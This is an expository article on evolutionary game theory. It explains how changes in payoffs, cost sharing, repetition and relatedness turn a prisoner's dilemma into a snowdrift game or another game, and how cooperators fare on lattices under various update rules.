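# From prisoner's dilemma to snowdrift game: how a change in payoffs alters the clustering of cooperators on a lattice

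## What are the two games, and how does a strategy spread on a lattice?

The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game are models of cooperation from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators do better than two defectors in both games, and a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The games differ in the best response to a defector, which is to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and to cooperate in the snowdrift game.

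Evolutionary game theory studies such games in large populations. Players with high payoffs leave more offspring, or other players copy them, so moves with high payoffs become common. The players may be people, animals or bacteria. A strategy here is the move a player makes against everyone it meets. The outcome depends on who meets whom. In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. On a lattice, a regular grid with one player on each site, players meet only their neighbours.

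### The two games in numbers

Four payoffs define each game. Two cooperators each get R, the reward, and two defectors each get P, the punishment. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor makes both suspects the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences. Silence is the cooperative move because it helps the other suspect, but each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In early 1950, Merrill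 Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison story to explain the game to psychologists.

Biologists mostly use a version of the prisoner's dilemma called the donation game, which has an explicit cost and benefit. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. A defector gives nothing and incurs no cost. If b = 3 and c = 2, two cooperators each receive 3 and lose 2, so R = 1. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector receives 3, so T = 3, and the cooperator loses 2 and receives nothing, so S = -2. Two defectors each get P = 0.

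In the snowdrift game, a blizzard has trapped two drivers on either side of a drift. Each can shovel or stay in the car. In the version on EvoLudo, a site of interactive tutorials on evolutionary games, two shovellers share the labour, but one is enough to get both drivers home. Both drivers therefore receive the benefit b of getting home if either shovels, and c is the cost of the whole job. With the same b = 3 and c = 2, two shovellers split the cost and each get R = 3 − 1 = 2. A lone shoveller bears the full cost and gets S = 3 − 2 = 1, while the driver who stays in the car gets T = 3. If neither shovels, both remain stuck and get P = 0. The ranking is now T > R > S > P.

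| | Payoff to a player who | Donation game | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | cooperates with a cooperator | b - c = 1 | b - c/2 = 2 |
| S | cooperates with a defector | -c = -2 | b - c = 1 |
| T | defects on a cooperator | b = 3 | b = 3 |
| P | defects on a defector | 0 | 0 |

Against a cooperator, defection is the best reply in both games. It earns 3 rather than 1 in the donation game and 3 rather than 2 in the snowdrift game. Against a defector, the best reply depends on the game. In the donation game it is still defection, which earns 0 rather than -2. In the snowdrift game it is cooperation, which earns 1 rather than 0, so the best reply there is always the opposite of the other player's move.

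The snowdrift game has two older names: economists and political scientists often call it chicken, and students of animal behaviour call it the hawk-dove game. In the hawk-dove version, two animals compete for a resource. Doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight until one is injured. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004) gives the conversion between the hawk-dove and snowdrift versions. For example, if the resource adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 4, two doves get 1 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 2, the dove gets 0, and two hawks average (2 - 4)/2 = -1. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the differences between them unchanged and gives 2, 3, 1 and 0, the snowdrift payoffs in the table.

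Both games are social dilemmas by the test in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006), which requires that groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors and that defectors do better than cooperators in every mixed group. In the donation game, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0, while in a mixed pair the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets -2. In the snowdrift game, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0, while in a mixed pair the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 1.

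The snowdrift dilemma is milder, though, because a single defector doesn't reduce the pair's total payoff. In the donation game, each defection destroys value, since the pair earns 2 in total if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. In the snowdrift game, the pair earns 4 whether one driver shovels or both do, because clearing the drift takes the same work. A single defector gains 1 unit at the other driver's expense, and value is lost only when both stay in their cars. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) counts the snowdrift game as a social dilemma only when 2R > T + S, which excludes this case because the two sides are equal under the cost-sharing payoffs. In a population, however, some pairs of drivers both stay idle, and the total loss depends on how often this happens.

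### What happens in a well-mixed population

The usual tool for this case is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Let x be the share of cooperators, F the average payoff of a cooperator and G the average payoff of a defector. The share of cooperators grows at a rate proportional to how far F exceeds the average payoff of the whole population, which is xF + (1 - x)G. Subtracting that average from F leaves (1 - x)(F - G), so the equation becomes

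dx/dt = x(1 - x)(F - G).

The factor x(1 - x) is positive whenever both types are present, so the sign of F - G alone determines the direction of change.

In the donation game, a player meets a cooperator with probability x and then receives b, whatever its own move. A cooperator also loses c in every interaction. In *Game theory and physics*, Hauert and Szabó (2005) show that a cooperator's expected payoff is therefore F = xb - c and a defector's is G = xb, so F - G = -c at every value of x. In the numerical example, cooperators always earn 2 less than defectors. Their share therefore falls from any starting point short of 100 per cent until everyone defects and earns 0, although each player would earn 1 if everyone cooperated.

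For the snowdrift game the averages are

F = x(b - c/2) + (1 - x)(b - c) and G = xb,

and the difference is F - G = (b - c) - x(b - c/2). With b = 3 and c = 2 this is 1 - 2x. When only a tenth of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 1.1 and a defector 0.3, so cooperation spreads. When nine tenths cooperate, the cooperator averages 1.9 and the defector 2.7, so it shrinks. The two forces balance where F = G, at

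x = (b - c)/(b - c/2) = 1 - c/(2b - c),

which is the stable share that Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, report. Here it equals one half. For any snowdrift payoffs, Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, gives the share as (S - P)/(T + S - R - P), and the example again yields 1/2.

Cooperators persist at this balance, but a quarter of all meetings are between two defectors. The average payoff is therefore 1.5, below the 2 that a population of only cooperators would earn.

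Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, list four assumptions behind the replicator equation: an infinite population, random meetings, no mutation, and growth that is linear in the difference of payoffs. A lattice breaks the assumption of random meetings and may also break that of linear growth, depending on how players change their moves.

### The lattice model

A simulation starts by placing a cooperator or a defector at random on each site of a square grid. The edges usually wrap around, so that players on the right border are neighbours of those on the left, and everyone has the same number of neighbours. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) uses the two standard neighbourhoods. In the von Neumann neighbourhood, a player has four neighbours, to the north, east, south and west. The Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal neighbours, making eight.

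Each player then plays the game once with every neighbour, using the same move against all of them, and adds up the payoffs. A cooperator with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours collects 1 + 1 - 2 - 2 = -2 in the donation game and 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 in the snowdrift game. Next, the player compares its total with those of its neighbours and may copy a neighbour's move. In a biological reading, copying means that the neighbour's offspring takes over the player's site.

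Players can revise their moves all at once or one at a time. Under synchronous updating, everyone plays, then everyone revises their move using the same set of payoff totals. This suits populations whose generations do not overlap. Under asynchronous updating, the program draws a player at random, calculates the payoffs around it and lets it revise its move before drawing the next. On a lattice of N sites, one generation is N draws, so each player gets one chance to revise per generation on average.

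The cycle repeats until the share of cooperators settles. Studies differ considerably in how long they allow for this. Hauert used grids of 51 by 51 players, ran them for 24 generations and averaged over the next 24. Hauert notes that such a short run tends to overestimate the rarer strategy. Roca and colleagues ran 10,000 players for 10,000 generations and averaged the last 1,000 generations across 100 separate runs.

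### Rules for changing a move

"Compares and may take over" can mean several things, and the example below shows how much they differ. It uses a piece of a lattice where each player has four neighbours and plays the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2. The player in brackets is about to revise its move.

```
       C
    D  C  D
 D  D [D] D  C
    D  D  C
       D
```

The central defector has one cooperating neighbour, to the north, and earns 3. That cooperator also has one cooperating neighbour and earns 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. The defector to the east has two cooperating neighbours and earns 6. The defectors to the south and west earn 3 and 0. The central player's choice depends on its neighbours' totals, which depend on their own neighbours, so all thirteen sites affect it.

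Under proportional imitation, also called the replicator rule, the player picks one neighbour at random. If that neighbour earned more, the player copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Roca and colleagues divide the difference by the number of neighbours times the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, here 4 × 3 = 12, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The central player picks the northern cooperator one time in four and then copies it with probability (5 - 3)/12, so its chance of becoming a cooperator is 1 in 24. Hauert calls a closely related rule "imitate the better".

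Unconditional imitation is deterministic. The player copies the neighbour with the highest total, provided that this total exceeds its own. In the example, the eastern defector has the highest total, 6, so the central player keeps defecting, although a neighbouring cooperator also scores higher than it does. Hauert calls this rule "best takes over". *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) still uses it, with players on a four-neighbour lattice following their highest-scoring neighbour.

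A player who follows best response takes its neighbours' present moves as given and picks the move that would earn it more against them. In the snowdrift game, a central defector with one cooperator and three defectors around it gets 3 but would get 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 by cooperating, so it switches. Because it doesn't copy other players, it can bring back a move that has died out, which an imitator cannot do. In the donation game, defection is always the best response, because it earns more against each neighbour whatever that neighbour does. Many models add some error to the rule. In *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026), players choose the better move with a probability that rises with its advantage, and "myopic" means that they look only at their neighbours' present moves.

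Two other rules are common. Under the Fermi rule, a player picks a random neighbour and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(-βd)), where d is the neighbour's total minus its own and β sets how strongly payoffs affect the choice. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) uses β = 10, at which the central player would copy the northern cooperator almost every time it picked it. At β = 0.1 the probability is only 0.55, and the player will often copy neighbours who did worse. The limit of very small β is called weak selection. Under the death-birth rule, a random player dies and one of its neighbours takes over the empty site, with probability proportional to that neighbour's payoff. If the central player died, the northern cooperator would take over its site with probability 5/(5 + 6 + 3 + 0), or about 36 per cent.

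So the same player in the same neighbourhood stays a defector under unconditional imitation, cooperates for certain under best response, and has a small chance of changing strategy under proportional imitation. Roca and colleagues note that the choice of rule generally doesn't affect the final outcome in a well-mixed population but can be decisive on a lattice. They treat proportional imitation as the fairest test of the lattice's own effect, because this rule reproduces the replicator equation in a large well-mixed population. If a study puts players on a lattice and also gives them a different rule, a change in the outcome may not be due to the lattice alone.

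In simulations of these models, cooperators can survive on a lattice in the prisoner's dilemma, though they would die out in a well-mixed population. The snowdrift game is the milder dilemma, yet Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that a lattice often leaves fewer cooperators in this game than a well-mixed population would.

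## Which change in the payoffs turns a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game?

The two games differ only in the order of S and P. To turn a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game, a change in costs or benefits must therefore make S greater than P while keeping T the highest payoff and R the second highest.

Many changes to the payoffs don't turn a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 2 has R = 1, S = -2, T = 3 and P = 0. Adding 2 to each payoff and dividing by 3 gives R = 1, S = 0, T = 5/3 and P = 2/3. S is no longer negative, but P has risen too, and every best reply is the same as before. Researchers often rescale payoffs like this to reduce two parameters to one, which can make the same game look like a new one.

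### Sharing the benefit

Doebeli and Hauert turn the prisoner's dilemma into the snowdrift game by making the benefit of cooperation available to both players and letting two cooperators share the cost. It helps to make these two changes separately.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 2, if only the cost changes, so that two cooperators bear 1 each instead of 2, R rises from 1 to 2. A lone cooperator still bears a cost of 2 and receives nothing, so S = -2 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If only the benefit changes, one act of cooperation gives 3 to both players, and a second adds nothing because the road is already clear. A lone cooperator then gets 3 - 2 = 1, so S is now above P. Two cooperators each bear the full cost and also get 1, so R equals S. Splitting the cost as well raises R to 2, which gives the snowdrift game.

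Sharing the benefit moves S past P, but whether this produces a snowdrift game depends on the size of the cooperator's own share and on how benefits combine. The rule given by EvoLudo is therefore a little too loose. According to EvoLudo, a snowdrift game arises whenever the cooperator as well as the recipient benefits from cooperation, as in yeast, whose cells secrete an enzyme that releases food for themselves and their neighbours. Suppose each act gives b to the partner and a to the actor at a cost c to the actor, and that benefits simply add up. Then R = a + b - c, S = a - c, T = b and P = 0. A snowdrift game needs both S > P, which requires a > c, and T > R, which requires a < c, so no value of a produces one. As a grows past c, the game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to a game in which cooperating is always the better choice.

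In a snowdrift game, the second cooperator adds less than the first. *A single 'weight-lifting' game covers all kinds of games* (Yamamoto, Ito and colleagues, 2019) models this with two people who have to lift a weight. Each can lift, at a cost c, or only pretend to, and both gain b if the weight goes up. Whether or not the other person lifts, lifting is better than pretending only if it raises the chance of success by more than c/b. In a prisoner's dilemma, the first and second lifters each raise the chance by less than c/b, although the two increases add up to more than c/b. The game becomes a snowdrift game if the first lifter's increase rises above c/b while the second's stays below it.

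Suppose the prize is b = 10, the cost of lifting is c = 4, and the chance of success is 60 per cent with two lifters and zero with none. If each lifter adds 30 percentage points, then R = 2, S = -1, T = 3 and P = 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the first lifter adds 50 points and the second adds 10, then R = 2, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 0, which is a snowdrift game. The prize, the cost and the pair's chance of success are the same in both cases.

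The snowdrift story fits this pattern even though its drivers split a fixed cost. Hauert points out in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* that splitting costs is mathematically equivalent to giving each cooperator a fixed cost and letting the benefit depend on the number of cooperators. With b = 3 and c = 2, the payoffs are the same if every shoveller bears the full cost of 2, the first brings each driver a benefit of 3, and the second brings each driver 1 more. The cost of 2 lies between these two benefits.

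### Raising the cost

The other route keeps the snowdrift payoff formulas but raises c by making the snow heavier. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, use the same two drivers for both games. If b is larger than c, the drivers are in a snowdrift game. If c is larger than b, a driver who does all the shovelling suffers a net loss, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which Taylor and Day call the blizzard game. In the table, b stays at 3 and c increases.

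| c | R = b - c/2 | S = b - c | T = b | P | Game | Stable share of cooperators, well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | snowdrift | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | snowdrift | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | borderline | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | -1 | 3 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma | 0 |

The table shows the reverse change when read from bottom to top. An easier way of shovelling turns a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game if it lowers c below b. The dilemma also has an upper limit at c = 2b, which is 6 here. Above that, two shovellers end up worse off even when they share the work, and Hauert and Miękisz (2018) note in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* that the dilemma disappears because both players prefer mutual defection.

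The formula for the threshold depends on what b stands for, though the threshold itself is the same. In *Evolution of Cooperation*, which combines these games with kinship and repeated play, b is the two drivers' combined benefit, so each gets b/2 and the game changes type at c = b/2.

In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators falls gradually to zero as c rises to b, where the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. It stays at zero for any higher c.

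The prisoner's dilemma at the bottom of the table is not a donation game. In a donation game, switching from cooperation to defection gains a player c whatever the other player does, so T - R = P - S. Hauert and Miękisz call this property equal gains from switching. In the blizzard game with c = 4, switching gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. In general the two gains are c/2 and c - b, which are equal only at c = 2b. At that point R has fallen to P and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, so no value of c makes the blizzard game both a prisoner's dilemma and a donation game.

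In the snowdrift game, a driver who shovels alone still gets both drivers home, so the pair's total payoff is the same whether one of them defects or neither does.

### One parameter for each game

To write the snowdrift game with a single parameter, divide all four payoffs by R = b - c/2. P stays at 0 and R becomes 1. The other two become

S = (b - c)/(b - c/2) = 1 - c/(2b - c) = 1 - v,

T = b/(b - c/2) = 1 + c/(2b - c) = 1 + v,

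where v = c/(2b - c) is the cost ratio of the snowdrift game. In the example with b = 3 and c = 2, v is 1/2. The stable share of cooperators in a well-mixed population is simply 1 - v.

Adding c to every payoff in the donation game and dividing by b gives R = 1, S = 0, T = 1 + u and P = u, where u = c/b. *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations* (Fu, Nowak and Hauert, 2010) uses these two forms to compare the games on a lattice. Both ratios rise from 0 to 1 as c rises from 0 to b.

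A direct comparison also needs P = 0 in both games. Subtracting u from the donation payoffs and dividing by 1 - u gives

S = -u/(1 - u) = -c/(b - c) and T = 1/(1 - u) = b/(b - c).

Other papers parametrise the games differently, so their thresholds need converting before comparison. Hauert's tutorial on structured populations writes the donation game as S = -r and T = 1 + r, with R = 1 and P = 0, and describes r as c/b, but those payoffs require r = c/(b - c). The error is small at low cost, where c/b = 0.1 gives r = 0.11, but at c/b = 2/3 the correct r is 2. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* divides the snowdrift payoffs by b and uses c/b as its parameter, so the same standard example has a cost ratio of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

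### The two games on one map

Setting R = 1 and P = 0 leaves only T and S to vary, so every game in which R exceeds P becomes a point on a plane. Hauert's 2002 study of lattice games divides this plane into twelve regions by the ranking of the payoffs. The sketch shows the part of the plane that Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez simulate in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008).

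```
  S
  1 +--------------------+--------------------+
    |                    |  s                 |
    |                    |      s             |
    |      harmony       |          s         |
    |                    | snowdrift    s     |
    |                    |                  s |
  0 +--------------------+====================+
    |                    |  d                 |
    |                    |      d             |
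    |     stag hunt      |          d         |
    |                    | prisoner's   d     |
    |                    | dilemma          d |
 -1 +--------------------+--------------------+
    0                    1                    2   T
```

In the harmony game, cooperation is the best reply to either move. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to match the other player's move, so a well-mixed population ends up all cooperating or all defecting, depending on the initial fraction of cooperators.

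The points marked s are snowdrift games with shared costs. Since T = 1 + v and S = 1 - v, they lie on the line T + S = 2. The points marked d are donation games, which lie on T + S = 1. The lines are parallel, so raising c in the snowdrift game never produces a donation game. Sharing the benefit and the cost moves the game from the lower line to the upper one, from T = 3 and S = -2 to T = 1.5 and S = 0.5 in the example. Raising the cost moves a snowdrift game down the upper line, which enters the prisoner's dilemma at T = 2 and S = 0. That point is on the edge of the sketch, so Roca and colleagues' maps contain every snowdrift game with shared costs but no blizzard games.

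Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 study compared games on two different lines, the snowdrift line and the donation line, so it changed more than the order of S and P. The prisoner's dilemma in Hauert's tutorial to the study has T = 1 + r and S = -r, which puts it on the donation line. Taylor and Day describe the result as a shift in the shape of the clusters at the point where cost and benefit are equal, as if the simulations had followed one line across the border. Fu and colleagues, whose players had eight neighbours and used proportional imitation, found that cooperators on the snowdrift line died out at v of about 0.78, so none were left to form compact clusters when the rising cost turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma at v = 1.

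The line T + S = 2 is a convention, and a "stronger" snowdrift dilemma can mean something quite different in a paper that uses another line. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* uses snowdrift games in which the gain from exploiting a cooperator equals the gain from cooperating with a defector, so that T = 1 + δ and S = δ. These games lie on a line that crosses T + S = 2 at v = 1/2 but slopes upwards to the right. A well-mixed population settles at half cooperators everywhere on this line, whereas the share of cooperators falls from 1 to 0 along the cost-sharing line.

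### The borderline game

The double line in the sketch marks the weak prisoner's dilemma, where S = P = 0 and T lies between 1 and 2. A player facing a defector gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so neither move is the better reply. Fu and colleagues trace the game to Martin Nowak and Robert May's 1992 lattice simulations and stress how much it differs from the forms in u and v.

Many lattice studies nevertheless treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* sets P equal to S and claims that the results carry over to more elaborate payoffs. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) justifies this treatment on the grounds that a tiny positive P would restore the strict ranking T > R > P > S without changing the conclusions.

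That argument is sound, but it applies equally to the snowdrift game. Under unconditional imitation only the order of the totals matters, so a small enough change in P has no effect unless two totals were tied. The same is true of a tiny positive S, which would make the game a snowdrift game. Results from the borderline game are therefore no more about the prisoner's dilemma than about the snowdrift game. Raising T doesn't make the game a prisoner's dilemma either, because it stays on the border. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* itself recommends the donation game as the better one-parameter model.

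### When a constant is harmless

Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes the type of game. Whether it changes a simulation depends on the rule players use to change moves. Roca and colleagues point out that neither operation affects proportional imitation or unconditional imitation when everyone has the same number of neighbours. Under proportional imitation, for instance, doubling the payoffs doubles both the difference between two players' payoffs and the range by which the rule divides it, so the ratio stays the same.

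Under the Fermi rule, multiplying every payoff by a constant changes how strongly payoffs affect copying. With β = 0.1, a player copies a neighbour who is 2 ahead with probability 0.55, and doubling all payoffs raises this to 0.60, just as doubling β would. When players copy in proportion to payoff, adding a constant to every payoff also changes how strongly payoffs affect copying. In the earlier death-birth example, adding 1 to every payoff in the game adds 4 to every total and lowers the northern cooperator's chance of taking over the empty site from 36 to 30 per cent.

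Adding a constant to a single column of the payoff table is riskier. For example, everyone who meets a cooperator might get a bonus regardless of its own move. Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 2 and add 3 to both payoffs against a cooperator, so that R rises from 1 to 4 and T from 3 to 6. In a well-mixed population all players meet cooperators equally often, so the bonus raises the average payoffs F and G by the same 3x, and F - G stays at -2. Hauert and Miękisz note that such column constants never affect the replicator equation, but that they generally do affect other dynamics and structured populations.

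The failure is easy to see at a straight border between cooperators and defectors on a lattice with four neighbours per player.

```
 C   C   D   D
 C  [C] [D]  D
 C   C   D   D
```

The cooperator in brackets has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it earns 1 + 1 + 1 - 2 = 1. The defector beside it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 3. An imitating cooperator may therefore copy the defector, but the defector will not copy the cooperator. With the bonus, which the cooperator collects three times and the defector once, the cooperator earns 4 + 4 + 4 - 2 = 10 and the defector earns 6, so the defector may now copy the cooperator.

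The new payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 6 and c = 2. Doubling the benefit does not change the dynamics of a well-mixed population, but on the lattice it makes this border move in the opposite direction.

Adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix can change the outcome even without a lattice. Hauert and Miękisz consider a well-mixed population in which the two players who compare payoffs have also played each other. In the snowdrift game with b = 3, c = 2 and four games per player, the stable share of cooperators by their formula is 1/6 instead of 1/2, because the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 1 in the game they play with each other. Adding 3 to the payoffs against cooperators widens this difference from 2 to 5, and the cooperators die out.

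On networks where some players have more neighbours than others, even adding the same constant to every payoff can change the outcome, as Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) show in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*. If players add up their payoffs from all their neighbours, a constant of 1 gives 10 more to a player with ten neighbours and 2 more to a player with two, which shifts the gap between them by 8 although the game itself has not changed. The two forms of the donation game above, with P = u and with P = 0, are interchangeable on a lattice but would be different models on such a network.

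Averaging payoffs over neighbours removes the problem, but also any advantage of having many connections. Luthi and colleagues prefer to subtract from each payoff the amount a player can guarantee itself, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma and S in the snowdrift game, and then add up the remainders.

### Measuring the strength of a dilemma

The two gains from switching also measure how hard it is to cooperate. A player gains T - R by defecting against a cooperator and P - S by defecting against a defector. Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, call T - R the gamble-intending dilemma and P - S the risk-averting dilemma. If both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only T - R is positive, it is a snowdrift game, and if only P - S is positive, it is a stag hunt.

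In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators,

G - F = x(T - R) + (1 - x)(P - S),

so each measure counts as often as players meet the corresponding opponent. A change in the sign of P - S may therefore have little effect where that term carries little weight. *Evolving cognitive environment drives critical transitions in voluntary vaccination dynamics* describes such a case. Its prisoner's dilemma and its snowdrift game gave strikingly similar results, partly because many more people stayed healthy without a vaccine (about 40 to 60 per cent) than fell ill despite having one (5 to 15 per cent). The first outcome enters the model through T - R and the second through P - S.

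The plain differences are enough for an infinite well-mixed population, but Ito and Tanimoto report that they can fall short once a mechanism such as a network supports cooperation. Dividing both by R - P, the gain from mutual cooperation, corrects this. In the border example, the bonus for meeting a cooperator left T - R and P - S at 2 each but raised R - P from 1 to 4, so the scaled strengths fell from 2 to 0.5. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) weakens the dilemma in the same way, holding both differences at 1 while increasing R - P.

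With R = 1 and P = 0, the scaled strengths are T - 1 and -S, so they can be read off the T-S plane. Both equal u/(1 - u) in the donation game. In the snowdrift game with shared costs they are v and v - 1, which always differ by 1. *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* identifies this difference as a boundary. When the difference is greater than 1, 2R is less than T + S, and two players who take turns exploiting each other earn more than two who always cooperate. On the cost-sharing line, both pairs earn the same, whether the game is a snowdrift or a blizzard.

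## What other processes change the type of a dilemma?

Repeated meetings, kinship, competition between groups and the evolution of the payoffs can all change T - R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and P - S, the gain from defecting against a defector. A prisoner's dilemma becomes a snowdrift game only if P - S turns negative while T - R stays positive. These processes often produce a stag hunt or a harmony game instead.

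In *Transforming the Dilemma*, Taylor and Nowak (2007) express several of these processes as operations on the payoff matrix. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, work out the payoffs to cooperators and defectors once the process operates, and use these as the new R, S, T and P. The usual analysis of a well-mixed population then applies to the new matrix.

### Repeated meetings and reputation

Suppose two players meet repeatedly, with probability q of another round after each one, so that they play 1/(1 - q) rounds on average. Defectors always defect. Cooperators play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move. Two cooperators therefore get R in every round, and two defectors get P. In a mixed pair, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T in the first round, and both get P from then on.

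If the donation game with b = 3 and c = 2 continues after each round with probability q = 0.8, it lasts five rounds on average. R rises from 1 to 5, while S = -2, T = 3 and P = 0 stay the same. The best reply to tit-for-tat is now tit-for-tat, and the best reply to defection is still defection, so the game is a stag hunt. In a well-mixed population, cooperators spread only if they make up more than half of the population at the start.

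Repetition can't turn a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player loses P - S in the first round and nothing after that, so this difference is the same however many rounds there are. Repetition lowers only T - R, which becomes negative once q exceeds (T - R)/(T - P), which is 2/3 in the example.

Reputation, like repetition, can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Taylor and Nowak's version, players meet only once, and a cooperator refuses to help a partner it knows to be a defector. Let q be the probability of knowing a partner's reputation. The payoff matrix is then the repeated game's matrix divided by the average number of rounds, with q replacing the probability of another round, so the threshold is the same.

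Repetition can turn a snowdrift game into a harmony game. With b = 3, c = 2 and two rounds on average, the payoffs become R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0, so tit-for-tat earns more than unconditional defection against either strategy.

### Relatives

Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Taylor and Nowak model it with a method that John Maynard Smith proposed for the hawk-dove game. They add r times the partner's payoff to each player's own, where r is the pair's relatedness, between 0 and 1. They also divide the sum by 1 + r to keep the pair's total constant, but this doesn't change the ranking of the payoffs, so the figures below omit it.

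In the donation game with R = 1, S = -2, T = 3 and P = 0, the new payoffs are

R = 1 + r, S = -2 + 3r, T = 3 - 2r, P = 0.

Both T - R and P - S are now 2 - 3r, so they change sign together at r = 2/3. The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game without passing through a snowdrift game. The threshold is c/b, as in Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for altruism toward relatives to spread.

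The blizzard game with b = 3 and c = 4 is also a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 1, S = -1, T = 3 and P = 0. Relatedness changes its payoffs to

R = 1 + r, S = -1 + 3r, T = 3 - r, P = 0.

Here P - S is 1 - 3r, which is negative when r is above 1/3, and T - R is 2 - 2r, which is positive until r = 1. The game is therefore a snowdrift game for r between 1/3 and 1. In a well-mixed population with these payoffs, the stable share of cooperators is (3r - 1)/(1 + r), which rises from zero at r = 1/3 to one at r = 1.

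| Original game | r | R | S | T | P | New game | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | 1/2 | 1.5 | -0.5 | 2 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma | 0 |
| Donation | 3/4 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | harmony | 100% |
| Blizzard | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | snowdrift | 33% |
| Blizzard | 3/4 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0 | snowdrift | 71% |

The two games behave differently because T + S equals R + P in the donation game but exceeds it in the blizzard game. The gain from defecting against a cooperator minus the gain from defecting against a defector is

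(T - R) - (P - S) = (T + S) - (R + P).

Relatedness r multiplies T + S - R - P by 1 + r, so the sign of this quantity never changes. If it is positive, P - S reaches zero first as r rises, and the game becomes a snowdrift game. If it is negative, T - R reaches zero first, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If it is zero, both differences reach zero at the same r. For example, a donation game in which two cooperators split the cost has R = 2, S = -2, T = 3 and P = 0. Here T + S is 1 and R + P is 2, so the quantity is negative, and the game is a stag hunt for r between 1/4 and 2/3.

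Taylor and Nowak's closing summary swaps the conditions for a snowdrift game and a stag hunt, but their derivation gives them correctly.

### Two ways to model kinship

*Evolution of Cooperation* models kin selection as assortment, meaning that players meet their own type more often than by chance. In a simple version, a player meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. The donation game then has the same threshold of 2/3, but the blizzard game becomes a snowdrift game only for r between 1/2 and 2/3, instead of between 1/3 and 1. At r = 0.6, for instance, S becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (-1) = 0.2 and T becomes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, while R and P stay at 1 and 0.

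Both methods turn the blizzard game into a snowdrift game, but the range of relatedness over which this happens depends on how the model represents kinship. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* explains why a fixed payoff matrix may not be enough. Any symmetric game can be rewritten as one in which costs and benefits add up, without changing how selection acts, but the payoffs in the new matrix must depend on the share of cooperators.

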